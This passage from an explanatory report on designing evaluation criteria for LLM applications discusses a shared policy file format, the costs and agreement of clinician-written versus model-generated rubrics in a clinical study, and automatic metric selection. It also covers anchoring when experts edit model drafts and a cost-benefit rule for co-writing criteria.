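Many rules apply to more than one application, so each owner shouldn't have to start from nothing. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common file format for rules. Each entry names a risk, lists what a reply may and may not contain, and gives a type of response, such as refusing or passing the conversation to a person. Every file has a version number.

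Two applications can use the same format to set conflicting rules. One sample policy, for a place where adults can legally drink, forbids helping minors get alcohol but lets the assistant explain the legal drinking age. Another, for a place where alcohol is illegal, forbids any information about it, including recipes, and has the assistant suggest alternatives. Telling a model only that alcohol is a sensitive subject wouldn't be enough for it to apply the right policy.

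To test the format, five specialists in law, security and AI discussed 102 draft policies, and a sixth person with real authority in the organisation decided which to approve. The discussion reduced the number to 80, partly because many of the drafts overlapped. In a separate trial, three legal experts wrote a new policy without difficulty, although they copied the file into Word to edit it. Both trials were small, but they suggest that owners who can't program could use such a format.

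Participants mostly ignored the fields for the version and type of response, which Baracaldo and colleagues suggest developers can fill in later. That may be fine for a version number, but the type of response is the most important part of the shop's refund rule. If the owner wrote only that a reply can't contain a refund above $100, a developer might make the assistant refuse the customer instead of contacting staff.

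An evaluator could keep a shared set of rules for all online shops, such as protecting customers' addresses, and ask each owner to add rules for their own shop. Conflicts are likely, for example if the shared rules allow refunds of up to $250 but an owner's rules don't. The Granite tools include a program that looks for cases where one policy allows what another forbids. The program relies on similarity between topics, so a person still has to confirm each conflict and decide which rule applies.

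### What a specification leaves out

The shop's specification is good partly because the owner had already read some replies. The rules about split refunds and late replacements came from criteria drift, and an owner who wrote the specification before reading any replies would probably have left them out. Generated tests may reveal some such gaps, but Microsoft warns that artificial conversations can miss failures that occur only in real use. The owner should also read some real conversations and add to the specification when one raises a new question.

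Specifications also go out of date. Some outdated rules are easy to notice because they cause test failures. If the shop raises its refund limit to $150, correct refunds of $120 will start to fail, and someone will probably ask why. Other changes cause no failures. If a developer gives the assistant a new tool for issuing store credit, the assistant could issue $300 in credit without breaking the rule about refunds, and every existing test would still pass.

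Changes to an application can also remove behaviour the owner still wants. In the *FlowCheck* study, three AI coding systems each built a scheduling application in which a speaker could have only one slot. When the researchers asked for several speakers per slot, all three systems dropped the original limit, although the two rules were compatible. A written rule would have made the loss easier to detect, unless someone had mistakenly deleted it in the same update.

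If the evaluator records which sentence of the specification each criterion came from, then when the owner changes the refund limit, the evaluator can find and replace only the criteria and tests that depend on it. No existing sentence mentions a new tool, so whenever a developer adds one, the evaluator should ask the owner what the assistant may do with it and when a person has to approve.

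## What does each approach cost, and how accurate is it?

A written specification takes less of the owner's time than a series of meetings but still costs far more than a rubric that a model writes in seconds. The best figures on the difference come from a clinical study in which Shah and colleagues recorded the cost of clinicians' rubrics and generated rubrics for the same application, and how closely the two kinds of rubric agreed.

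### The clinical documentation study

Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for the study's test of Hyperscribe, the application that drafts chart entries. There were two rubrics for each of 823 cases. Of those cases, 736 came from real visits, and a model wrote the other 87.

Before writing a rubric, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history and compared three to five notes that Hyperscribe had written under different settings. The rubric then had to pass the study's test, which required every score for the best note to be higher than every score for the worst. For example, if the best note scored 80, 85 and 90, the rubric would fail if the worst note scored 82 even once.

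This is a good test of whether a judge can apply a rubric as its author intended, but a weaker one of whether the rubric suits other notes, because the clinicians wrote it just after comparing these notes. The best note typically scored 83 percentage points higher than the worst, partly because the researchers had rejected rubrics that didn't separate the two.

OpenAI's o3 model generated one rubric per case from the same transcript, history and existing chart note. It wasn't given any of Hyperscribe's drafts, and its rubrics didn't have to pass the test.

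| | Clinicians | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | 3,108 accepted | 823 |
| Clinicians' time | 919 hours | None |
| Total cost of writing | About $91,900 | About $14 |
| Cost per rubric | About $29.50 | About $0.02 |

These figures are based on $100 an hour for a clinician's time. Shah and colleagues report a cost difference of roughly 1,000 times, but the rounded costs per rubric give nearly 1,500. The study didn't use all the acceptable rubrics the clinicians produced, so the cost per case is more useful for planning than the cost per rubric. Each case took about 67 minutes of clinician time, or $112, including training.

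The ratio covers only the cost of writing the rubrics. A companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), reports that running seven versions of Hyperscribe and scoring about 57,000 notes cost another $25,000. Including the clinicians' time, the evaluation cost about $117,000, between four and five times as much as the computing alone. Generating the rubrics would therefore still save a large share of the evaluation budget, but less than 99.9%.

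#### How closely the rankings agreed

Each version of Hyperscribe wrote ten notes per case, and each rubric ranked them by score. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of notes. Ignoring ties:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1. Ten notes make 45 pairs, so two rubrics that order 32 pairs the same way and 13 the opposite way have a tau of (32 − 13)/45, or 0.42.

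| Version of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the first four versions, clinicians' rubrics agreed clearly better with each other than with o3's. For the last three, agreement was 0.42–0.46 between a clinician and o3, and 0.38–0.43 between two clinicians.

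However, most of the change came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. Their average tau fell from about 0.53 to 0.41, while the average between clinicians and o3 rose only from 0.38 to 0.44. Shah and colleagues attribute the fall to scores bunching near the maximum. The median score rose from about 84% to 95%, and in the last three versions at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. When nearly all the notes are good, their order depends on small differences that even experts disagree about.

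The smaller rise is harder to explain. Shah and colleagues credit an improvement in the generated rubrics, but o3 wrote only one rubric per case and the study used it for all seven versions, so the rubrics stayed the same while the notes changed. Perhaps the later notes differed more in ways that o3's rubrics covered.

#### What the agreement doesn't show

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that two rubrics can rank notes the same way for different reasons. If one rewards thoroughness and the other rewards correct drug doses, their rankings will match as long as the thorough notes also have the right doses, but will differ when a thorough note has a dangerous dosing error. An evaluator who wants to catch that error needs to know which criteria are in the rubric, and can't infer them from a tau of 0.42.

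Some of the agreement also came from the study's design. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one against repeating information already in the chart. The median clinician's rubric had five criteria, so about two of the five covered the same subjects whoever wrote it. Clinicians could also start from a rubric pre-filled from the case. Shared starting points would make rubrics more alike, but the study doesn't report how many clinicians used them.

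The lead authors also had an interest in the result, because they work for Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe and paid for the clinicians' work. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it would help if another group repeated the study on a different product.

The clinicians who wrote the rubrics weren't deciding how Hyperscribe should behave in a particular practice. Of the 107 comments Shah and colleagues collected from practices using the product, 18 were about notes that were too detailed or too brief. The team concluded that no level of detail was right for everyone and let users set their own. Another 22 comments were about the controls. For example, users couldn't stop a recording while it was paused, which no rubric for the notes would have caught.

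### Using ratings to choose the criteria

Clinicians spent much of their time turning their judgment into words. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, ask people only to rate outputs, e.g. with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and let a model write the criteria. Their system works in four steps:

1. **Generate.** A model writes ten single criteria and five rubrics for the task. The system also builds two LLM judges, one that sees rated examples and one with an automatically tuned prompt.
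2. **Retrieve.** The system adds these 17 measures to a library of 48 existing ones, then selects the 30 that seem most relevant.
3. **Regress.** It applies all 30 to the rated outputs and calculates which combination best predicts the ratings. It keeps the five with the largest weights, recalculates, and drops any generated measure with a negative weight.
4. **Report.** It lists the chosen measures, their weights and how well they match the ratings.

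The third step uses a method called partial least squares. If *X* holds the measures' scores on a common scale and *y* holds the ratings, it looks for the weights *w* that maximise

cov(Xw, y)², where the squares of the weights add up to 1

Each measure's weight is then proportional to its correlation with the ratings. The method suits this task because it still works with few ratings and many overlapping measures.

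Regression is much better at finding what usually matters to the owner than at finding a rare but serious failure. If the shop's owner rejected every reply that refunded more than $100, a criterion about passing requests to staff could get a large weight. But if the rated replies included only one large refund, rejecting it would hardly affect the correlation, and the criterion might not make the top five.

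#### The gain over a plain judge

Ryan and colleagues compared AutoMetrics with an LLM judge given the same instructions as the original human raters. The table shows Kendall's tau with human ratings when Qwen3-32B was the underlying model.

| Task | Plain judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Helpfulness of chat replies | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 |
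| Code suggestions | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel plans | 0.276 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics did better on all five tasks, though two of the gains were small. Ryan and colleagues report a 33.4% improvement on product descriptions, but the improvement calculated from the table is 40%. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics beat the plain judge on four tasks but fell from 0.199 to −0.034 on travel plans. The system had only 37 rated travel plans to learn from, and a measure can match so few ratings by chance.

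On the three tasks with enough data to test, accuracy stopped improving at about 80 ratings. If an owner took a minute per rating and their time was worth $100 an hour, 80 ratings would cost about $133. That would pay for measures covering the whole application, and is close to the cost of a single case in the clinical study.

One result is encouraging for rules like the shop's. Ryan and colleagues ran an airline support agent repeatedly on 25 tasks and gave AutoMetrics the outcomes in place of human ratings. AutoMetrics kept three measures, including whether the agent passed customers to a person when it reached the limits of the policy. When they used these measures to improve the agent, its success rate on new tasks rose from 60% to 72%. Using the true outcomes instead raised it to 68%, but the difference between the two improved rates could easily be chance. They still recommend that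 an expert review the measures and remove any that reflect quirks of the data.

### Editing a model's draft

The owner can also save time by correcting criteria that a model has drafted, but this can still take a lot of work. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, two models drafted the rubrics and six experts reviewed them. The rubrics still took about 150 hours of human effort.

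#### What reviewers change

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, studied how engineers edited rubrics drafted by a model. For each of 50 bugs at Google, the model read the bug report and a correct fix, then drafted a rubric for judging other fixes. Engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, and the median change was equivalent to 14% of the draft's length. They deleted text from 39 drafts, reworded text in 14 and added text to only three. Many of the deletions removed unnecessary requirements, such as a rule that every fix be minimal.

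The edits made an LLM judge more accurate. On 115 fixes, it agreed with the engineers' verdicts 70% of the time with the drafts and 78% with the edited rubrics. The two kinds of mistake changed in opposite directions, however. Working back from the published rates gives roughly these numbers:

| Judge's mistake | Draft rubric | Edited rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a good fix | 15 | 3 |
| Accepted a bad fix | 19 | 22 |

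Deleting criteria made the judge more lenient, which helps if the draft rubric rejects too many good outputs. The shop has the opposite problem, since its generated rubric accepts a refund that the owner would reject. The comparison also favours the edited rubrics somewhat, because the engineers used them when they decided which fixes were good.

The three additions could mean that the drafts were nearly complete, which is plausible when the model has seen a correct fix, or that reviewers didn't notice what was missing. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The $100 limit is this kind of omission. An owner reading six sensible criteria about friendliness and accuracy might well approve them all without thinking about refunds.

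#### Anchoring

People also tend to stay close to what they see first, which psychologists call anchoring. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The LLM Effect* with four policy experts listing the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two of them received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and mostly merged or removed topics instead of adding their own. They ended with 12 topics, while the two who started without a list ended with 27.

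All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five had no equivalent in the model's list, including policing and surveillance, which came up rarely but the experts insisted on keeping. With only four people, some of the difference between the pairs may come from the individuals or the interviews they read. But the result resembles the shop's problem, because the model found the common topics and missed a few rare ones that mattered.

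Other studies measured how a model's help affects speed and results on related tasks. Choi and colleagues also had the experts label paragraphs by topic. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a larger labelling experiment with 410 online workers. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, had 34 students look for flaws such as vague or contradictory wording in software requirements, with and without ChatGPT. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed clinicians who could start from a model's draft.

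| Study | Effect on time | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Experts worked 133.5% faster | Agreement with the model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% |
| Schroeder and colleagues | No faster | Overlap with the model's labels rose from 40% to 81–87% |
| Broccia and colleagues | No clear difference | Students identified flaws less accurately |
| *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* | Faster writing, but longer reading cancelled the gain | Clinicians used the draft for 58% of messages |

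People may feel they are saving effort even when they aren't saving time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. The online workers who saw suggestions were also more confident in their answers. Most of these studies used older models, and better drafts should need less correction, but people might be less likely to question a more convincing draft.

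Anchoring can make a generated rubric look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues compared the same GPT-4 labels with two sets of human labels. The F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who hadn't seen GPT-4's suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had. The same bias arises when an evaluator shows an owner a generated rubric, gets it back with light edits and treats the close match as evidence that the rubric is good.

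#### Letting the owner write first

Models can be more useful after the owner has written something. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), 26 people compared their own requirements for a product with a model's revisions. In 43% of 130 comparisons, they said the revision correctly included something they hadn't mentioned.

The owner should still approve each change. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), the judge's agreement with people fell by 15–20% when a model expanded experts' criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, but it rose when a few brief examples were added to each criterion.

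Before showing the owner a draft rubric, an evaluator could therefore ask for a few things the application must always or never do, much as experts in the staged workflow write criteria before they read outputs. The shop's owner would probably mention refunds. The draft could then remind the owner of requirements they had forgotten. It should be short, because the cost of human review is one reason Tkachenko and colleagues give for keeping rubrics small.

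None of these studies timed owners writing criteria with and without a draft and then compared the resulting verdicts. Shi and colleagues plan to measure the time and effort of editing, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

### When the extra cost pays for itself

An evaluator can weigh cost against accuracy with a simple rule. Suppose the evaluation ends in one verdict on each application, such as whether it is ready to launch. The verdict is wrong if the evaluator passes an application that the owner would reject after a full investigation, or rejects one that the owner would pass. Co-writing is worth the money if:

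(reduction in the chance of a wrong verdict) × (cost of a wrong verdict) > (extra cost of co-writing)

The numbers in this example are invented. Co-writing criteria costs $2,000 per application and generating them costs $2, a difference of $1,998. Co-writing reduces the chance of a wrong verdict from 20% to 10%, so it is worth the extra money if a wrong verdict would cost more than $19,980 ($1,998 divided by 0.10).

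Co-writing criteria for 200 applications at $2,000 each would cost an evaluator $400,000. Co-writing them for only the 20 riskiest applications and generating the rest at $2 each would cost $40,360. To see which plan is best overall, suppose a wrong verdict costs $100,000 for each of the 20 riskiest applications and $1,000 for each of the others.

| Plan | Cost of criteria | Expected cost of wrong verdicts | Total |
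|---|---|---|---|
| Generate all | $400 | $436,000 | $436,400 |
| Co-write all | $400,000 | $218,000 | $618,000 |
| Co-write the 20 riskiest | $40,360 | $236,000 | $276,360 |

With these numbers, co-writing everything is the worst plan, even though it produces the fewest wrong verdicts, because most of the money goes to applications where a mistake costs little. The mixed plan is still the best if some of the 20 are chosen wrongly. If five of the risky applications were put in the generated group and five ordinary ones were co-written instead, the total would rise to $325,860, still well below that of either other plan.

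#### Estimating the inputs

The evaluator can estimate the cost of co-writing fairly well because it is mostly people's time. Twenty hours at $100 an hour comes to $2,000, which would be more than enough for the shop but far too little for a project like Hyperscribe, where writing the rubrics for a single application cost about $91,900. Having the owner write a specification for a tool such as ASSERT would usually cost more than generating the criteria and less than co-writing them. The same rule applies if the evaluator also estimates the error rate of this approach.

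The reduction in wrong verdicts is much harder to estimate. If co-writing reduced the error rate only from 20% to 18%, the threshold in the example would rise from $19,980 to $99,900. Published results don't measure this reduction. RubricBench found a gap of more than 20 points between generated and human rubrics, but it tested deliberately difficult pairs of answers, whereas a verdict on an application draws on many replies. An evaluator could roughly estimate the reduction by co-writing criteria for a random sample of applications, then checking how often the verdict changes and whether the owner thinks the change is right.

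It also helps to separate the two kinds of mistake, since they rarely cost the same. The left side of the rule then becomes:

(fall in wrong passes × cost of a wrong pass) + (fall in wrong rejections × cost of a wrong rejection)

In the Google study, editing the drafts prevented about 12 wrong rejections and added about three wrong passes. Even ignoring the engineers' time, the edits were worthwhile only if a wrong pass was less than four times as harmful as a wrong rejection. For the shop, a wrong rejection might delay the assistant by a week, while a wrong pass could let the assistant pay out large refunds until someone noticed. So the owner's review would need to do more than delete unnecessary criteria.

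### Reuse and upkeep

The calculation so far assumes that the evaluator uses the criteria once, but most applications go through many versions. If the same criteria apply to *n* versions and each version needs a new verdict, co-writing pays for itself when:

n × (reduction in the chance of a wrong verdict) × (cost of a wrong verdict) > (extra cost of co-writing) + n × (extra upkeep per version)

Suppose there are ten versions, and keeping the co-written criteria up to date costs an extra $100 each time. The right side of the rule is then $1,998 + $1,000, and the threshold falls from $19,980 to $2,998. Co-writing may therefore be justified for an application that seemed too unimportant for it, if the developer updates the application often. For a prototype that the developer may abandon next month, it's safer to assume one version.

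The clinical team used its rubrics for seven versions, so the clinicians' time comes to about $13,100 per version, compared with about $3,600 to run and score each one. The rubrics also helped the team lower its running costs. In one version, it moved simpler steps to smaller models, which cut those costs by an estimated 20–30%, while the median score stayed at about 95%. Without a reusable rubric, clinicians would have had to reread the notes to check that the cheaper version was as good.

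Criteria also become less useful as an application improves. The cost of writing Hyperscribe's rubrics, spread evenly across versions, would take 26 versions to fall below the cost of running each one. But by version 5, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%, which left little room for the rubrics to show further improvement. Long before version 26, the team would probably need harder criteria to rank versions, although the old ones could still show whether an update had made the notes worse.

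Generated criteria need upkeep too. Generating a new rubric for each version of the application costs almost nothing, but the evaluator then has to rescore the old version before comparing the two. Ryan and colleagues found that AutoMetrics' measures became less accurate when a different model applied them, and recommend repeating the whole process when a better model comes out. If the rated outputs still resemble what the application produces, the evaluator can reuse the owner's ratings, and repeating the process may take only computing time. After a large update to the application, the owner may have to rate another 80 or so outputs.
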